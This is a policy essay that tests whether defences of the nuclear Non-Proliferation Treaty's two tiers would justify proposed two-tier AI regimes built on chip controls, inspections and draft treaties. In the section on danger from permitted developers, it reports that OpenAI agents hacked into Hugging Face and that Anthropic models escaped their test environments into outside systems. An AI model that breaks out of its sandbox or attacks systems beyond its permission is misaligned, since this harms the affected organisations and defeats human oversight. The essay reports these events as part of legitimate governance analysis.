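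Even a small effect ought to matter to someone who accepts Ford's priorities. If a nuclear war would be as bad as he says, the United States has good reason to ratify a test ban that requires little sacrifice just to make a few more governments willing to admit inspectors, provided the ban doesn't weaken deterrence.

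## Proposals that would divide states over advanced AI

Several writers have taken the NPT as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). A two-tier AI regime would allow some states, but not others, to develop the most capable AI systems. No treaty of this kind exists. The closest equivalent was a US export rule issued in January 2025 and dropped four months later, but researchers have proposed more ambitious schemes.

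Most of these schemes depend on controlling chips. Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model with far fewer chips. Very few companies can make these specialised chips. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) attributes more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value to the United States and its democratic allies. A handful of governments can therefore decide who gets advanced chips, much as the nuclear suppliers decide who gets reactors.

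### The American diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries. The figures below for the middle group come from a White House fact sheet.

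| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 close allies | Japan, South Korea, France, the United Kingdom | No national cap |
| About 120 other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country, or twice that for a government that reached a security agreement with Washington |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | None |

The United States was in none of the groups, since it set the limits and had none itself.

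These groups did not match the NPT's two classes. Japan and Germany, which the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons, were in the top group, while Russia and China, which it does not bar, were in the bottom group. India was again in a lower class than it wanted.

The cap did not bar countries in the middle group from building advanced AI. If Poland had put 50,000 chips in one place and run them at half their theoretical speed, they would have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 47 days. The rule began to restrict exports of a model's weights at that amount of training. But the American company xAI had put 100,000 chips in one data centre in 2024, so Poland would have started behind and probably fallen further behind. Companies that met American security standards could buy more than the national cap allowed, and small orders did not count towards it.

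The bureau would have checked compliance through licences, security conditions and reports from the companies that ran the data centres. The rule had no end date and contained no commitment to the lower groups comparable to Article VI. Washington could move a country up or down at any time without any other government's agreement.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on American companies and said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the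 bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule, and promised a formal notice and a replacement. Separate American controls on chip sales to China stayed in place.

Some American analysts still wanted tiers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping them but giving better terms to India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to strike deals with countries that had not sided with Washington or Beijing. It warned that stricter controls would cut American companies off from large markets. In July, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed data-centre partnerships that would let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy many chips, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the United States in computing power.

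### How the lower groups reacted

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. On the day Washington announced the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the limits on the other 17. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls and a violation of international trade rules.

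The Commission objected to where the rule had placed some of its member states, and the United States could have satisfied it by moving Poland and sixteen other countries up a group. China, however, objected to the controls themselves. Neither statement used the word "apartheid", although Iran's ambassador had applied it in 2010 to a similar subject, the supply of reactor fuel.

The rule also had American critics. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, argued that export controls should constrain adversaries and not allies such as the NATO members Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. It reported that the chip industry's trade association and others thought the tiers unrealistic and unenforceable.

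### Keeping AI from "rogue actors"

Two months after the diffusion rule, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published a broader plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

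*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that the great powers will restrain one another by threatening sabotage. If the United States seemed close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate everyone, China could hack the project or, in the last resort, bomb its data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Both countries could keep developing AI as long as neither sought total dominance.

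The nonproliferation part of the plan targets actors too unpredictable to deter, chiefly terrorists and "small pariah states". It would deny them advanced chips and bar everyone from publishing the weights of a model with expert-level skill in virology, because terrorists could download it. The three want several "responsible" states to have powerful AI, which they prefer to both a monopoly and general access. That chapter gives no test for telling a responsible state from a pariah and no procedure by which a pariah could requalify.

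It is not entirely clear whether China would be a partner in the plan's chip controls or a target of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to encourage China to guard its chips as carefully as fissile material. The two countries would then be keeping chips from others, much as the superpowers cooperated against new nuclear states in Coe and Vaynman's account. But the example of smuggling that Hendrycks and colleagues give is a firm in Singapore that secretly sends its chips on to China.

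Their comparison with the NPT is also loose. They write that the treaty united powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but its articles are about what states may have. A treaty to keep the bomb from terrorists would not have set different rules for France and Brazil.

To enforce the plan, sellers would need licences that identified each chip and its buyer. Officials would visit data centres to count the chips, and cameras would show whether anyone had moved them. New firmware, the basic software inside a chip, could report which country the chip was in and disable it if it entered a prohibited one. Some chips might also need regular permission from their supplier to keep working. That would hinder smugglers, but it would leave an honest buyer dependent on a foreign company or government, as India was when the United States stopped fuelling its reactors at Tarapur.

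The plan offers excluded states little for now. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff between the great powers to last for decades. Without setting a date, they hope that prosperity and better relations will eventually allow a slow, internationally supervised effort to build superintelligence, with an agreement on sharing the benefits.

### O'Keefe's club

*Chips for Peace* offers outsiders more. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, named it after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which promised to spread the civilian uses of nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

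- They would regulate the most advanced AI on their own territory to prevent catastrophes.
- Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in poorer countries.
- Together they would keep dangerous AI, and the chips and cloud computing needed to build it, from states outside the agreement.

Any member could build advanced AI if it met the common safety standards. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept the terms, so the division between states would depend on their behavior rather than on a fixed date like the NPT's 1967 cut-off. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, its supply of chips.

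Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would assess one another. O'Keefe also expects powerful members such as the United States to use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. He wants procedures that restrain those members from acting alone, though he leaves the details open.

Poorer members could choose among cheap access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology have fallen short, so he wants recipients to help design the benefits from the start. He also warns that a state given chips and model weights might keep them after leaving, whereas a subscription could be cancelled.

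The division between members and outsiders has no end date, but any outsider that qualified could join. Whether China could qualify is unclear, because O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should belong. He concedes that the plan would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. He also admits that chips are an imperfect counterpart to highly enriched uranium, because they have far more harmless uses. A state without chips would lose medical and commercial AI as well as the dangerous kind.

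Members would formally have equal duties but unequal bargaining power. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, since the only company that makes them is Dutch, while Kenya would have no comparable threat to make.

### Designs that would limit every state

Other proposals start from the view that nobody should build superintelligence yet. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed. MIRI is an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

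Their draft bans developers from using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetical operations to train a model, a little less than some leading models of 2025 needed, and requires approval for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared data centres. Sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would monitor the data centres continuously, and the draft protects whistleblowers. It also restricts some research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

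The United States and China would be under the same training limits as Uruguay, but they would have far more control over the agreement:

| | United States and China | Other members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on the largest training runs | Applies | Applies |
| Medium-sized runs | Inspectors from both countries must approve every run, including each other's | Need approval from both countries |
| Changes to the limits | Each has a veto | No veto |
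| Surprise inspections | Each can block one | May request one |
| Monitoring data | Receive all of it | Receive what the central body or the two powers share |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | Pay nothing |

The two powers would be the first members of an executive council that could later admit others. Scher and colleagues compare this council to the board of governors, which they attribute to the NPT. That board belongs to the IAEA, and none of its 35 members has a veto. The UN Security Council is a closer comparison, because either power could block a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site in its own country, though the other would still have its spies and satellites.

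The draft would also preserve some of the lead that exists when it takes effect. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mostly in the United States and China. Their owners could keep running them, but could not retrain them heavily. A country without such a model could use a published one or pay for access, but could not train its own equivalent. This partly resembles the 1967 cut-off, except that the early states would also have to stop. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as one of the plan's drawbacks.

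Members would normally deny AI chips and the machines for making them to states that refused to join. If a state inside or outside the agreement was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, from hacking to military strikes on its data centres. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence under the UN Charter and forbids members to use them as a pretext for taking territory. Every member would have the same right to strike, but few could safely use it against the United States.

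The limits could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a record of several years of success in controlling AI systems, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are more specific than anything in Article VI, but either of the two powers could veto lifting the limits even if the rest of the world thought the conditions had been met.

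### Diplomacy in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned their next exchange by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As announced, neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build.

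The United States has also been gathering partners for Pax Silica, a framework it leads to secure AI supply chains. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) recounts that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January. Pax Silica could one day become the core of a club like O'Keefe's, but it does not require its members to regulate AI for safety or forbid outsiders to develop it.

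## Which defences would hold for a two-tier AI regime

States left out of a two-tier AI regime could make the complaint India made against the NPT, and the regime's supporters would probably borrow the defences used for the NPT. Each defence depends on a premise about nuclear weapons or the treaty, and several of these premises are false for AI.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

By 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both suggested an international AI agency like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, replied that the technologies were too different. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make the fullest case against the comparison:

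- AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.
- Bomb makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI developers need nothing so easy to withhold. Chips come closest, and smugglers have reportedly taken many of them to China.
- Even a crude old bomb transforms a country's standing, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance.

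Other researchers still take the NPT as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the treaty and its inspections as one of the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find that among multilateral approaches to a powerful military technology, only non-proliferation has a strong historical precedent. Under their version, NPT+, a few great powers would keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else.

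*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows what will not work. The same applies to the defences of the NPT. Whether a defence carries over to AI depends on whether its own premise holds there. Neither the partial similarity between chips and uranium nor the fact that people can copy software is enough to decide that.

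### Drawing a line through graded capability

The 1967 cut-off date was workable because a nuclear test is a single event that is hard to hide, and because new nuclear powers appeared slowly.

AI development has no comparable event. Most proposals use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which is easy to define but a poor guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would have stopped GPT-4 and let DeepSeek-V3.2 through, although the Chinese model scores about 20 points higher on Epoch's index of capabilities. (For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, differ by 8 points.)

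Capability also spreads fast. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these "open" models. Others keep their models closed and sell access. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is smaller than the six to ten months the institute had measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capabilities in early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in hacking as of October. The real gaps may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

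Even an eight-month gap is short by diplomatic standards. The NPT took effect 38 months after its cut-off date. If an AI treaty took as long, people in the excluded states could by then have spent two and a half years using free models as good as the ones that had qualified the permitted states for their status.

That assumes companies would keep publishing weights, which an AI equivalent of Article I would have to forbid. Such a ban would need to start early, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Governments don't seem close to adopting one. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a new voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones.

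A defender might instead draw the line around states that can build a leading model, since downloading one doesn't give a country the data centres to train the next. This line is better because inspectors can count large clusters of chips. But the United States and its allies largely decide who gets those chips. If the American diffusion rule had survived and a treaty in 2030 classed Poland as a state without large data centres, Poland's status would be the result of Washington's export limits. Sweden, by contrast, had no bomb in 1967 mainly because its politicians had not decided to build one.

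Some two-tier designs could work without a natural line between peaceful and military AI. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that nuclear technology has hard lines between the two uses and AI has none. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* answers that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where the line lay, and that governments settled on thresholds by negotiation. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent led to such a dispute. States could likewise agree on a threshold for AI and revise it every year.

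However, a negotiated threshold is a choice, so the negotiators have to justify it. They can't say that it only records a fact, as defenders of the 1967 date do. The easiest threshold to justify would be a safety standard that any state could meet, like the one in O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, because it would leave no state permanently in the lower class.

### Consent when nobody signs

Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT formally accepted its status, but an export control needs no signature from the countries it restricts. The American diffusion rule put about 120 countries in its middle group without their agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this a practical advantage of non-proliferation regimes, which are easier to set up because they often don't need the consent of everyone they affect. The lack of consent also means that supporters of such controls can't use the consent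 defence. They can still say, correctly, that a country may choose whom it sells chips to, but that is a claim about the seller's rights.

Defenders of a two-tier AI treaty could argue that its members consented to it, although Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power fits AI better than it fits the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union needed West Germany and Sweden to join the NPT. The countries that make advanced chips could withhold them from Kenya whether or not it signed an AI treaty, so Kenya might sign just to get whatever benefits were on offer. A signature from China, the Netherlands or South Korea would be stronger evidence of consent, because the regime could hardly work without those countries.

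The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues raises a more serious problem because it would allow members to attack the data centres of an outside state that was trying to build superintelligence. The draft describes such attacks as self-defence, so lawyers would disagree about whether the Vienna Convention's rule against treaties imposed by force applied. But if a government signs because it might otherwise be bombed, its consent does not answer the apartheid charge. Few states would be in that position, but they would be giving up the most.

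Rival powers can also refuse to join a two-tier regime. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from arming. They expect no similar AI agreement until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean. If they are right, China would probably reject a treaty that fixed an American lead. It would probably accept one that fixed a joint lead over everyone else, but the remaining states would have more reason to call that treaty a cartel.

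### What membership could show later

Defenders of the NPT can point to its membership of about 190 states. Supporters of an AI treaty, which has no members, can only predict that states would join, and that prediction gives no state a reason to do so. The prediction may also be optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva committee that debated the NPT, has produced no major agreement in more than 25 years.

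If states did join, most of their signatures would mean little at first. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries. Many of them would therefore give up about as little by promising not to build the most advanced systems as Nauru did by joining the NPT. India and the Emirates have put real effort into developing their own AI, so their decisions on whether to join would be better evidence.

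A government's promise not to train a leading model could also become a bigger sacrifice over time. A government that can't afford to train one when it signs may be able to five years later, because developers keep learning to do more with less computation. Its decision to stay would then be stronger evidence of consent than its decision to join, provided that it was free to leave.

### Danger from other states and from permitted developers

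Half of the security argument applies well to AI. If a Brazilian company published a model that could help people make a dangerous virus, Argentina and countries on other continents would be at risk. A mutual promise by Brazil and Argentina not to build or publish such models could make both countries safer, as their nuclear promises did.

The promise would need inspectors to verify it. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and checking them could expose a country's code and training data. By contrast, IAEA inspectors who visit a power plant learn little about the country's army. Hatz also cites a more hopeful 2023 study, which concluded that verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on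 chips. Neither source estimates the chance of catching a cheat, which had to exceed one in three in the simplest form of the earlier worked example.

The other half of the argument is weak, because excluded states would have reason to fear the permitted developers. *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* (Jagannathan, 2026) recounts how swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in 2026. Anthropic's models got out of their testing areas and into the working systems of three outside organisations. In his chapter for Perry World House, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, blames competition for much of the carelessness. He pointed out in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if its rivals did.

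In the worked example, *h* was an unarmed state's loss from exposure to the nuclear powers. For AI, we can divide *h* into *c*, the loss from being open to coercion by the permitted states, and *r*, the loss from accidents and misuse at their companies. A country with its own advanced AI may escape *c*, but it would still suffer *r*, because having its own system would not make those companies more careful.

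Complying is then worth 3 − *c* − *r*, and cheating is worth 4 − 3*p* − *r* on average, where *p* is the chance of detection. The *r* cancels out, so a state does better by complying whenever *p* exceeds (1 + *c*)/3, however dangerous the permitted developers are.

That makes the agreement more stable than the total *h* would suggest, but excluded states may still get little from it. With *c* at 0.5 and *r* at 2, an excluded state gets 0.5 under the agreement. The state and its rival would each get −1 if both built advanced AI, and 3 if nobody built it, including the permitted developers. The agreement is better for them than unrestricted development, but most of the available safety would have to come from restraint by the states it exempts.

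Exclusion might also make *r* larger. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A regime strict enough to stop the spread of dangerous models might have left Hugging Face without that tool. A critic quoted in the same article thinks people overstate the value of open models for defence, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

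A two-tier regime could instead make *r* smaller if the permitted developers had no close competitors and used the time to be careful. But in one model of technology races, which Hatz summarises, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and a regime that left American and Chinese companies racing each other would keep that danger. Kumar (2026) makes a similar complaint on India's behalf in *Ahimsa against extinction*. He worries about superintelligence and its concentration in two countries, and writes that "capability may be concentrated, but the consequences are universal". So the security defence holds only if the permitted developers accept limits and inspections too.

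### Paying states that give up more

The nearest AI equivalent of extended deterrence would be to guarantee excluded states access to the permitted states' systems, perhaps with help against cyberattacks. Emery-Xu and colleagues include such access in NPT+ and warn that excluded states will protest if nobody compensates them.

In one way, this promise of AI services is easier to believe than a nuclear umbrella. Poland can't test whether an American president would risk Chicago for Warsaw, but it would know whether its AI services were working. The supplier would also earn money by providing them, whereas an American president who kept the nuclear promise might lose a city. However, a supplier can cut off a service in minutes. O'Keefe counts this as a safeguard, but the customer would have the same worry India had when the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur.

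American troops stationed in allied countries make a nuclear guarantee more believable. A supplier of AI could do the same for its promise by keeping a copy of the model in the customer's country, under joint control, with an agreement that neither government could switch it off alone. But every transfer of control would also weaken the exclusion. Contracts with several suppliers in different countries would avoid some of this problem. Joshi thinks countries that can't be fully independent in AI still need not depend on the United States or China.

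A two-tier AI regime would also require excluded states to give up more than the NPT does. A non-nuclear member can run reactors without making a bomb, but a state barred from building the most capable AI would lose its civilian uses too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as a deep but narrow change, because they transformed warfare but left most other sectors alone. They expect the changes from AI to be both deep and broad.

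Access to AI would make up for part of what an excluded state lost. Most countries use cars without making any, and a hospital in Peru can benefit from an American model. But Peru would keep paying for it, and the profits and skilled jobs would be elsewhere. The Express Tribune's *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) asks whether the global South will get to own AI or "merely rent it". Renting may not satisfy ambitious governments at any price. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that a great power will need independent, leading-edge AI for its economy and its armed forces.

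Current offers are small. The Telegraph India's *AI and multilateralism* describes a UN proposal for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries. Figures in the MIRI draft imply a price of about $31,000 per H100 chip, so the whole fund would buy about 96,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The Telegraph India article says that Meta alone reportedly uses more than 250,000.

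How much the regime owes excluded states also depends on how well it works. As long as companies publish open models, an excluded state can run one that is only months behind the best for ordinary purposes, so it loses fairly little. A regime that ended publication would be much better at stopping dangerous systems from spreading, but it would owe excluded states far more.

### What an expiry clause would need

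Article VI gave disarmament no date, no measure, no inspector and no penalty. The drafters of an AI treaty would not have to repeat this:

| Missing from Article VI | What an AI treaty could provide |
| --- | --- |
| Date | The permitted states' special status ends after five years unless most of the excluded members vote to renew it |
| Measure | Published safety tests that developers must pass before the limits end |
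| Inspector | One agency inspects data centres in permitted and excluded states alike |
| Penalty | A permitted state that breaks its promises loses its right to train the most advanced models |

The vote is the most important part of an expiry clause of this kind, because the privilege would end unless the states without it voted to continue it. They could also renew it only for a fixed term, whereas the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Letting the privilege lapse would also be a safer penalty than leaving the NPT. If non-nuclear states left the NPT, the bomb might spread, but a lapse would reduce the number of states building dangerous AI systems.

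The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closer to this than the NPT does, but it lets either the United States or China veto an end to the halt. However precise its conditions, the agreement would have the same weakness as Article VI, because the countries that benefit most from it could prolong it.

Governments may resist a fixed date because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. That uncertainty is a reason to allow renewal, but it doesn't require a veto.

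Export controls might fade even if nobody promises to end them. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that such regimes weaken as the threat behind them recedes, partly because companies want to sell to the excluded states. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a strict Western committee on exports to communist countries. The diffusion rule lasted only four months. But an excluded state can't plan around this, because the timing depends on what suits the states excluding it.

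An expiry clause also would not undo the advantages gained before it took effect. Dismantling a warhead removes the advantage it gave, but a company that has led in AI for five years keeps the money, data and skilled staff it gathered, even after the law treats everyone alike. Horowitz and Kahn, who mostly see AI's value as gradual, accept that superintelligence could conceivably give its creator a lasting lead. In that case the inequality might become permanent before the restrictions expired. A credible promise of equality would therefore require the permitted states to start sharing the technology well before the end date.

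### A catastrophe that people dispute

Christopher Ford argues that preventing catastrophe outweighs fairness. Few people deny that nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe, because Hiroshima showed what a single bomb can do, and the dispute is about how likely a nuclear war is. For AI, experts disagree about both whether a catastrophe could happen and how likely it is.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with governments "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept and say that AI is not a weapon. They take seriously the worry that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but think it is still uncertain whether the danger is real.

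Whether excluded states should accept the regime depends heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do them 100 units of harm and exclusion would do them 1. The regime is then worth accepting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A state that puts the chance at 10 per cent, and thinks the regime would halve it, expects to avoid 5 units of harm and should accept. A state that puts the chance at 0.1 per cent should refuse, because even a perfect regime would avoid only 0.1 units. Both decisions are reasonable given the states' estimates, and neither puts fairness before survival.

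The documented dangers are serious but much smaller than the threat to civilisation on which Ford's argument depends. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open model, GLM-5.3, had used security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each version attacked. That is a good reason for quicker updates and perhaps for limits on publishing such models.

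Even a high estimate of the risk doesn't justify two tiers. Ford could defend existing arsenals by saying that rivals can't safely give them up, but no state has a superintelligence yet. The people most afraid of superintelligence tend to want limits on every developer, as in the MIRI draft. A defence of exempting the United States and China therefore also has to claim that neither will stop developing it. That may be true, since Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which great powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. But the exempt states' own unwillingness to stop then becomes part of the case for exempting them, as the five nuclear powers' refusal to disarm does in the case for their exemption.

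Excluded governments would also want to know who made the estimate. An American assessment that AI is too dangerous for India but safe enough for American companies would persuade few people in Delhi. The UN's new forty-member scientific panel on AI might be a better source, if governments trusted it and it addressed this question directly.

### The companies behind the permitted states

States built the first nuclear weapons and kept control of them, but private companies lead in AI. A two-tier treaty that permitted the United States to develop advanced systems would in practice protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from foreign competitors. These companies could profit a great deal from that protection, whereas nuclear-weapon states make no profit from other countries' lack of warheads.

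Vaynman and Volpe treat this profit as useful. They propose "AI cartels", in which leading states and companies would set common standards for AI in weapons. They expect companies to join because membership can raise their prices and keep markets open to them. The same incentive could help enforce wider limits, but it would also make the apartheid charge harder to answer, because critics could say that safety rules were serving shareholders.

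Companies may also undermine the regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that companies seeking foreign customers will press for looser rules. A permitted state would therefore have to control its own companies to keep its promises, including a promise not to publish model weights.

One remedy would be for governments to tax permitted companies' revenue to fund the compensation owed to excluded states. They could also make these companies liable for accidents and require them to carry insurance, which Hatz notes is often the law for nuclear plant operators. A Kenyan hospital shut down by an American company's runaway agents could then claim damages from that company. These measures would shift some of the cost to the companies creating the risk, but they would not remove *r*.

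### Verdicts on the seven defences

| Defence | Premise in the nuclear case | Verdict for a two-tier AI regime | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The line records a fact | A test is a visible event, and new nuclear powers appear slowly | Fails | A threshold could be fair if states revise it and any state can qualify |
| Membership is voluntary | Every non-nuclear member signed | Fails for export controls, possible for a treaty | States can refuse or leave without facing force |
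| Nearly every state has joined | About 190 members | No evidence yet | States able to build advanced AI join and stay |
| Members are safer | Neighbours are a major source of danger | Holds in part | Permitted developers also accept limits and inspections |
| Allies are compensated | A protector's bomb replaces the ally's own | Could hold, at a higher price | No single government can cut off access |
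| The inequality is temporary | Article VI will lead to disarmament | Could hold better than for the NPT | The privilege expires by default, without a veto, and the technology is shared |
| Catastrophe outweighs fairness | A nuclear war could end civilisation | Depends on a disputed estimate | A trusted body finds the risk high, and exempting some states lowers it |
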